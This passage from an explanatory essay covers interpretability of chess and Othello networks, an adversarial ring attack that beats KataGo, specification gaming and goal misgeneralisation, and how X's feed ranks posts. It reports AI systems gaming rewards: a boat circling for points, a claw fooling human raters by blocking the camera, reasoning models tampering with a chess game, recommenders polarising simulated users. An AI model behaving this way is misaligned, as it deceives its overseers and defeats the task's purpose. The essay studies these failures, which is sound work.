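| Past 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count, but only slightly |
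| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts the popular opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight, and many concepts become far easier to read |
| Past 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle close to those that beginners learn from books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, judged games between these saved copies before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier copy's crude evaluation of what pieces are worth. He thought the next improvement, up to step 64,000, came mainly from better evaluation of king safety. The probes also showed piece values improving before king safety.

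AlphaZero's choice of openings developed less like that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares forward, and their first moves became more varied over the centuries. AlphaZero started by giving all first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. The moves it settled on also depended partly on chance. Experts consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez opening equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting parameters, two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply about the same probability. Someone who had seen only one run might have concluded that the reply it favoured was better.

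A probe establishes only a correlation. It may be detecting something that usually accompanies king safety, such as the number of defenders near the king, much as an image classifier can be right for the wrong reason. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there.

It is also hard to interpret a probe's failure to find a concept. McGrath and colleagues could barely detect some concepts, mostly those involving pawns, but their penalty on large probe weights may have made the probes miss information spread over many squares. Material and threats became harder to detect in the later layers as the network got stronger. The network might discard that information after using it, or encode it in a way that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

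Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another chess network, with 270 million parameters. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from the deep layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deep layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but the same decline would appear if the network had merely re-encoded familiar concepts.

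### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Those probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for previously undefined ones.

They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program learned late. For each position, AlphaZero's search leaves a record of the line it chose and of worse lines it considered. The researchers looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the activations, that met this condition at every step t along the lines:

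v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. If the weighted sum stays higher throughout the better plan, v may represent something the plan brings about, such as more active pieces. Many vectors can satisfy the condition, so the method favours one with few non-zero weights.

Most of the candidates were no use. Some stood for familiar ideas, and others fitted only a single position. The researchers checked whether each concept could help another player, starting with an artificial one. They took an early copy of the network that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.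 The researchers also tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining concept's vector better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those concepts, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, who had each held a world championship title, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

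| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from none out of four to two out of four.

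The result is striking because all four players improved and they were already among the best in the world, but it is also very small. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues, who call the experiment a proof of concept, report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder calculation gives weaker support. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen in about one in 18 such studies.

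It is harder to tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or simply realised that the puzzles called for odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but doubt that it had much effect on players who search for unobvious ideas all the time. Comparing them with a second group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions could have settled the question. The researchers had made this comparison with the artificial student, which learned more from the concept's own positions than from others.

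The researchers also had trouble putting the concepts into words. They describe the one behind the bishop manoeuvre as using tactical threats against weaknesses for strategic ends, but concede that it is not immediately clear what its two published examples have in common. AlphaZero may have learned a single idea that people have no name for, or the vector may combine several ideas that a chess player would keep separate.

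### Looking ahead without a search

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter can change that information and see how the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with Leela Chess Zero, a version of AlphaZero built by volunteers. They tested only the network that proposes moves, without Leela's search. This network turns the current board into a probability for each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it still earns a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

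Nobody programmed the network to look ahead. It might choose moves using patterns alone, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, or it might have learned to work out what happens next. To find positions where patterns should fail, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the move to g6.

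Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to test this square by square with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a copy of the puzzle with one small change, selected because it alters the strong network's choice but hardly affects the weak one's.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite one square's activations with those from the altered copy.
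4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

At layer 10, overwriting the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a move with a probability of 50 per cent would drop to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, overwriting the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce the same 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

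Jenner and colleagues also traced part of the route the information takes. Leela is a type of network called a transformer, and its attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. In one head in the twelfth layer, the researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the later landing square back to the first one, or from h4 to g6 in the example. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the player's best next move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

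This is better evidence than a probe alone could give, because the researchers changed the information and the move changed with it. But it applies to a narrow set of positions. They had picked puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and in most of those puzzles the single weight mattered less. Sacrifices were also overrepresented. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so some of the machinery the researchers found may be specific to sacrifices. They claim only to have shown that Leela looks ahead in some positions.

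Training would plausibly produce some look-ahead, because AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves its search will favour, and a network that anticipates consequences will predict them better. McGrath and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Their probes could detect in the network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The probe for Stockfish's rating of a position also made some of its worst errors halfway through exchanges of queens. Misjudging such positions does Stockfish little harm, because its search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to allow for the recapture.

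Cruz (2025) extended the experiments on Leela in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead (presumably counting each player's moves separately, as Jenner and colleagues did) and considered several possible lines. How it did so varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move retains only a small probability. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, a network can have a working method for finding the right move and still choose a habitual one.

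### Boards reconstructed from lists of moves

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, but the language model that Li and colleagues trained in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) received only records of Othello games, each a list of squares. They trained it to predict the next legal move. The board is hard to follow from such a list because one move can change squares all over it. A player who places a disc turns over every line of enemy discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's own colour.

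The model, Othello-GPT, reliably produced legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could have done so either by using superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow which or by keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues found that probes could recover the board position from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions could change to match.

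Weighted-sum probes had not worked well for them, though, so they needed a more complicated kind. Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, but the model predicts moves for both sides in turn and records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Write m = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and no weighted sum of m and t gives this product in all four cases. When Nanda and colleagues trained weighted-sum probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes worked, and they could steer the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. The earlier probes had done badly because of what the researchers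 chose to look for, which is a good reason for caution about calling the deep layers of chess networks "alien".

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a weighted-sum probe succeeds even on an Othello model with a single layer. Such a model has little room to replay a game move by move, so the probe's success may not mean that the model is doing so. The steering experiments are harder to dismiss. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) also reports that seven different language models learned similar board features, which could be matched to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

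A model can keep track of the board without playing well. Othello-GPT's task was to name legal moves, whether or not they were good. Each of these models was also trained only on records of one type of game, so they are a poor guide to how well a general chatbot would play.

The chess network that Lomasov and colleagues examined plays well, with an Elo rating of 2750. It treats chess as a problem of predicting sequences and uses no search. But they note that its play drops much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game and keeps nearly all the other rules. King safety and control of the centre still matter there. A strong human player would also play somewhat worse without memorised openings, but hardly that much worse, so a good deal of the network's strength must depend on the usual arrangement of the pieces.

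### The encircling attack on KataGo

Chess960 is a change of conditions that anyone might try, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a Go program to search for conditions in which its opponent would fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes their attack on KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. They trained their program in games against KataGo, so it learned whatever worked against that one opponent and did not have to become good at Go in general.

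In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. In the attack that worked, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

The attack could still beat KataGo even when the program searched with ten million visits per move, over 6,000 times as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero used. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the technique and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

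### How great strength and a crude mistake fit together

A program's rating reflects the positions that come up in its ordinary games. If a decisive fight over a ring occurs in one such game in 100,000, a program that always loses these fights loses at most one game in 100,000 because of them, far too few to notice in its results. But an opponent who can steer every second game into such a fight will win at least half of the games.

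Self-play can also keep training from correcting the mistake. If both copies of the program rate a ring as safe, the opposing copy has no reason to attack it. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and training on that result reinforces the wrong evaluation. Millions more such games would not help much, because both copies make the same mistake.

A deeper search may not help either. If the capture is many moves away and the network rates every position before it as good for KataGo, the search averages evaluations that all contain the same error. It may also rarely explore the attacking moves, because the network rates them as poor.

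A made-up rule shows how a network might count liberties correctly for nearly every group but miscount them for rings. Suppose each stone starts with its own number of liberties, and at every layer passes to each neighbour that number plus whatever it has received from the other direction. In a row of 20 stones with three liberties between them, the totals stop growing once they have travelled from end to end, and every stone has the correct answer, three. In a ring of 20 stones, which has no ends, the totals keep growing. After 20 layers they have gone all the way round in both directions, and each stone's total includes every liberty at least twice, giving six or more instead of three. Adding layers makes the error larger. KataGo's network may work differently, but a rule like this would pass almost any test based on ordinary games.

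The evidence that these networks contain concepts is compatible with the success of the ring attack. The probes of AlphaZero used positions from human games, and the experiments on Leela used puzzles that it solved. Both show that a network can hold and use real knowledge of the game in positions like those, but neither was designed to find positions where that knowledge fails.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests this defence. The researchers trained their attacker further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attacker as well. Another attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536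 visits per move.

Both figures are lower than those Wang and colleagues achieved against a version without this training, so the defence made the attack harder. But each time the researchers found a new variation. The differences in shape have little bearing on correct play, and people handle all the variations easily because they can count the liberties of a big ring in the same way as those of a small one. This suggests that by mid-2024 KataGo had learned more about the particular rings in its training than about rings in general.

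## When does a system do what it was told but not what was meant?

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. KataGo's loss of a ring of stones is a different kind of failure, because KataGo usually loses the game as well and so scores badly on its training objective. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two overlapping causes of specification gaming. The objective may reward the wrong thing, or the environment may contain a loophole, such as a bug in a simulator. Goal misgeneralisation can look similar, but in that case the objective is sound. The system has learned a different rule that matched the objective throughout training but later conflicts with it.

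### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

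The boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets worth 100 points each, for a total of 4,000. The lagoon is 20 seconds from the start, with six targets on the way, and each circle takes seven seconds and earns 300 points. In two minutes the boat can collect 600 points on the way and complete 14 circles, for a total of 4,800. Circling earns about 43 points a second, compared with about 33 for racing.

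A 1,000-point bonus for finishing fixes the problem if the game stops after two minutes, but not if it runs for three.

| Plan | 2 minutes, no bonus | 2 minutes, bonus | 3 minutes, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Circle until time runs out | 4,800 | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| Circle eight times, then finish | not enough time | not enough time | 7,400 |

With the extra minute, the best plan is to circle for most of that time and then finish the race, so the bonus makes the boat finish nearly a minute late.

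DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of that design, engineers give every position a number Φ, such as the percentage of the course completed, and reward each move by the change in that number:

reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

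If a boat gains points for moving forward along the course and loses them for moving back, going round in a circle gives it no net points. This scoring works for a race because progress along a course is easy to define. It helps less with a task such as giving a beginner a good practice game, where the engineers would first have to work out what to measure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a condition under which maximising an imperfect score does limited damage. The score must differ from the true value by at most ε for every available policy, including those nobody has tried. The policy with the highest score can then be worth at most 2ε less than the best policy, since the score may overrate the former by ε and underrate the latter by ε. OpenAI's assumption was probably close to true for human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, but it was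 badly wrong for a boat that circles.

### A person as the judge

OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy, and a little of it might well have corrected the boat's behaviour, because anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. Human feedback worked less well in a robotics experiment that OpenAI described the following year, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection. The program controlled a robot claw that had to grasp an object. Occasionally, a person watched two video clips of its attempts and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and training favoured behaviour like that in the chosen clips. The clips showed the scene from a single camera, and the program learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

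The researchers wanted a firm grasp but rewarded another proxy, a person's opinion of a flat picture. The program could exploit this without any concept of a viewer, because training reinforced whatever people approved. The team solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Chat assistants that flatter the people who rate them present the same difficulty, but the remedy is less obvious.

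### Winning by leaving the battlefield

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of cooperation between learned policies, produced one failure of each kind of specification gaming. In the test, a separate policy controls each unit in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers first rewarded the units for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, and Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off. That objective was faulty in the same way as the CoastRunners score.

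Experiments without these intermediate rewards had a loophole. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the project, recalled that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the area in which the learned policies controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over the units, and it was fairly good at fighting, so it earned the reward for them.

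The objective was sound, because the researchers did want their side to win. They had assumed that the learned policies would do the fighting, but nothing in the software enforced this. They closed the loophole by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the team had instead penalised the units for leaving, the case would have counted as a problem with the reward. The two causes are hard to separate because the reward and the environment together define the task.

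A loophole can also go unnoticed until a stronger system finds it. In one task based on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the program has to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained a program that succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, which nobody had managed before, but it never left the first level. The program killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance at random. When a monster next to the character happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The researchers suspected that their program found this trick, which earlier ones had missed, because it explored the game more thoroughly. The failure of weaker systems to find a loophole is therefore poor evidence that none exists. In 2025 researchers reported that when reasoning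 models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, were told to beat a chess engine, they had tampered with the game instead of playing it.

### The coin at the end of the level

A program can go wrong even if its objective is sound and its environment has no loophole. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied, so the program could not memorise a sequence of moves, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

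The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The program still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected more coins than a program that couldn't detect them would have hit by accident, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the rewards did not favour the rule the researchers intended. This is a case of underspecification, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program went for the coin far more often. A rough calculation suggests why so few levels can matter. If a program that always goes right hits half of the moved coins by accident, it averages 9.9 points a level instead of 10, a small difference that consistently favours going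 for the coin.

Since the coin had always been beside a wall, the program might have been heading for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the program's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had learned a different substitute for the coin, and gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

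In another experiment, the researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers cared about colour or shape, which the training reward did not specify.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues apply that term only to systems that keep the abilities they would need for the intended task. One of their examples is a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert bot that did so. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the program followed it and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own rewards. When they instead turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count only the first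 failure as goal misgeneralisation. That failure also led to a lower score, because the program that skilfully followed the wrong bot scored well below zero, while one that did nothing useful would usually have scored 0 or 1.

For developers, the practical difference between goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming is whether the fault shows up in the score. The CoinRun program's score falls when somebody moves the coin, so a more varied test would expose the fault. Researchers have to watch the circling boat to notice its fault, because its score only improves.

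Varied training is the simplest remedy for goal misgeneralisation, but developers have to guess which features that appear together in training will later appear separately. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that led a program to pursue the coin after initial training only on levels with the coin at the right. The program then kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards there. Langosco and colleagues' program had no practice on such levels, so the method addresses a somewhat easier problem.

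### Horses with a source tag

An image classifier can make much the same mistake as the CoinRun program by learning to detect something that merely accompanies the right answer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

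Two image classifiers did well on test pictures of horses. To see what each relied on, researchers divided its output for a picture among the pixels. For the first classifier, a deep neural network, the largest shares fell on the horse and its rider. For the other, which used an older technique, they often fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag giving their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, that classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its classification changed from "car" to "horse".

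The labels were correct, so nobody had given the classifier a faulty objective. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so high accuracy did not reveal the problem. Similarly, the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the software added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they checked pictures by hand, and found it only with a program that groups a classifier's decisions by which parts of the picture mattered.

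### What a collection of surprises can show

*AI Finds A Way*, which describes the claw, StarCraft and NetHack cases, contains 26 accounts that represent the work of over 100 researchers. Dharna and colleagues asked through their professional networks and social media for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and approached some researchers directly. Sixteen of the accounts were new, and the other ten came from interviews, blog posts and papers. They mostly left out experiments designed to test whether a system would misbehave, because they wanted surprises that arose during other research.

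Researchers had previously passed on many of these stories by word of mouth, so first-hand accounts are an improvement. A single well-documented case proves that something can happen, but similar cases from different methods are more informative. A simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid forward on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground, and an earlier program based on artificial evolution had made a six-legged robot travel upside down. This suggests that such tricks come from the task at least as much as from any one training method.

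The collection can't show how often systems behave like this, because nobody knows how many projects the 26 cases came from. They would be 2.6 per cent of 1,000 projects but 0.026 per cent of 100,000. People rarely write in about training that went as planned, and they can't report a trick they never noticed. The mix of cases is unreliable too, because the call asked particularly for unsafe ones. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may well be true, but to establish it someone would have to choose a set of projects before knowing how they turned out, inspect them all and count those with unexpected behaviour.

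### Would the designer endorse it?

AlphaGo's move 37 and Libratus's overbets were also surprises, but they delighted the systems' designers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unexpected strategy need not be unacceptable, and that a high score does not prove that a system has done the intended task. To tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, it is better to ask whether the designer would endorse the behaviour after seeing it, which is true of move 37 but not of the circling boat.

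Whether a system has done what was meant depends on what its designer wanted. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two programs that illustrate this. One played Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball, and learned to dig tunnels at the corners, an efficient strategy that people also use. The other played a pinball game and ignored the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, which would soon make a real pinball machine stop the game. The nudging might satisfy someone who wanted the highest possible score in that piece of software, but not someone who wanted a program that could play pinball. Similarly, the humanoid that slid on its hips pleased its makers, who were looking for as many ways of moving as possible, but it would have been useless to anyone who needed a robot that walks.

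The designer also has to see enough of what the system is doing. A team working with physicists in Lausanne trained a program to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. Martin Riedmiller, one of the team's leaders, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists were in awe when the program first kept the plasma stable for two seconds. But it had used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the program's control and successfully retrained it.

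Anyone who saw only the plasma measurements would have endorsed the first controller, just as the people who watched the claw through one camera approved of its grasp. The test therefore depends on someone checking the consequences, and on how much of them the designer can see. It also does not settle whether the designer is the right person to ask, since a company may be content with a feed that raises engagement even if its users are not.

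## Why does a feed promote posts that nobody chose to promote?

Employees at X and Facebook decide which reactions count and how much, rather than choosing individual posts to promote. A ranking model estimates how likely each viewer is to react in each way, and software adds up the weighted results for every post. This can fill a feed with posts that the employees would never have picked and the viewers do not enjoy. X's feed is the easiest to study because the company, known as Twitter until 2023, has published several versions of the code behind "For You", its default feed.

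### From 1,700 candidates to one feed

A platform can't score every post for every viewer, so its software first gathers candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that this stage collects about 1,700 posts in the code that X released in September 2025. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest from about 35 sources of posts by strangers.

The 2026 code finds strangers' posts with two neural networks. One turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a viewer with (0.8, 0.1) would total 0.74 with a post at (0.9, 0.2), but only 0.17 with a post at (0.1, 0.9).

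Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked. For each remaining post, the ranking model predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation from Elon Musk's AI company, lists 15 of them. They include liking, replying, reposting, visiting the author's profile and lingering on the post, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. The software combines the predictions like this:

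score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The sum includes every action, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Further rules adjust the score, for example when one author has several posts among the candidates. The software sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, and removes any that have been deleted or that count as spam or gore. It then adds advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. The viewer's reactions go into the data for the next round of training.

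### A pleasant post and an irritating one

Suppose a like is worth 1 and a reply is worth 10. One post is pleasant, and the other irritates people into answering.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Irritating | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.43 |

The irritating post scores more than twice as high with fewer than a third as many likes. The two posts tie when a reply is worth 2⅓ likes, and the irritating one scores higher at any value above that. This can happen even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate, because the designers used replies as a proxy for good conversation and the formula counts an insult the same as a thank-you.

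A negative weight can correct this, but only if annoyed viewers take the action that carries it, such as blocking the author. If one viewer in 200 would block the author of the irritating post, and nobody would block the other author, a block needs a weight of −46 to make the two scores equal. If a viewer instead replies angrily and closes the app, the reply raises the post's score.

These invented weights are less extreme than Twitter's. Bekavac and Mayer report that, in documentation accompanying the 2023 release, a reply was worth 27 likes and a reply that the post's author engaged with was worth 150. At 27 to 1, the irritating post would score 1.11 and the pleasant one 0.37. An early reading by a former Facebook data scientist, quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 reposts, which would be 54 likes. The difference may come from a revision, because the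 Knight First Amendment Institute notes that Twitter had updated the file once after its release. Twitter also weighted negative reactions heavily. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives weights of about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the author responds to, so one expected report would cancel about five such replies.

X's current model scores each candidate post independently of the others, which keeps scores consistent and lets the software reuse them. But this means a post's score doesn't account for the other posts in the feed, and people may tolerate one argument but tire of ten. xAI describes a correction for repeated authors, but none for ten arguments by different people.

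### The feed trains on its own choices

A feed learns only from reactions to posts it has shown. Suppose a viewer would reply to one in ten posts about gardening and one in ten about politics. The feed shows her ten of each and, by chance, gets two replies about politics and none about gardening, so it estimates her reply rates at 0.2 for politics and 0 for gardening. If it now always shows the topic with the higher estimate, she sees only politics. The estimate for politics drifts down towards the true 0.1, but the estimate for gardening stays at 0 because the feed shows her no more gardening posts.

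Real ranking models also learn from other viewers, so they are less likely to get stuck on two or three accidental replies. Engineers can also show some posts at random. AlphaZero's training similarly added noise to make the program try neglected moves. Bekavac and Mayer found an option to add random noise in X's 2025 ranking code, though the code can't show whether X uses it.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this kind of loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They repeatedly trained recommenders on the behaviour of simulated users who had already received recommendations. The users' choices became more alike, but the recommendations did not become correspondingly more useful.

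People who write posts are also part of the feedback loop. After reading X's May 2026 code, helloai advised people who want a bigger audience to answer the replies under their own posts and to write long posts that hold attention. If enough of them follow this advice, the next model will train on a platform with more such posts, whether or not readers wanted them.

### Could a feed gain by changing its users' tastes?

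The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by making users more predictable than by serving their existing tastes. The argument depends on how far into the future clicks count towards the reward. Suppose a user clicks on 10 per cent of gardening posts and 5 per cent of political ones, but after seeing 20 political posts he becomes absorbed and clicks on 20 per cent of later ones.

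| Number of posts | Reactions if all are about gardening | Reactions if all are about politics |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

A system that optimizes only for the next post shows him gardening every time. A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for the total over 100 posts would do better by showing him politics from the start, and it could learn this by trial and error without needing any concept of persuasion.

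Researchers have found in simulations that recommenders can learn to change users' preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on simulated users whom political posts could polarise. It learned to polarise them because this raised later engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also used simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, and proposed ways to predict such shifts before a system is released and to penalise them. Both simulations assumed that users' tastes could change. The results show that training can find this strategy if real people change in the same way, and that assumption is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

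Feeds can influence people's views. In an experiment on X described by Nature Asia (2026), users of the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities. A feed could have this effect as a side effect of predicting reactions well. Nobody appears to have shown that a feed in use learned to change people's tastes because the change increased its later reward.

X's formula gives little direct incentive to change viewers' tastes, since each prediction is about one viewer's reaction to one post. YouTube is closer to the case Russell had in mind. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement-learning recommender in use there. Even without reinforcement learning, if a company tests two ranking models for six months and keeps the one whose users come back more often, it may select a model that changes tastes, though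 neither was trained to do so.

### Twitter's code and X's code

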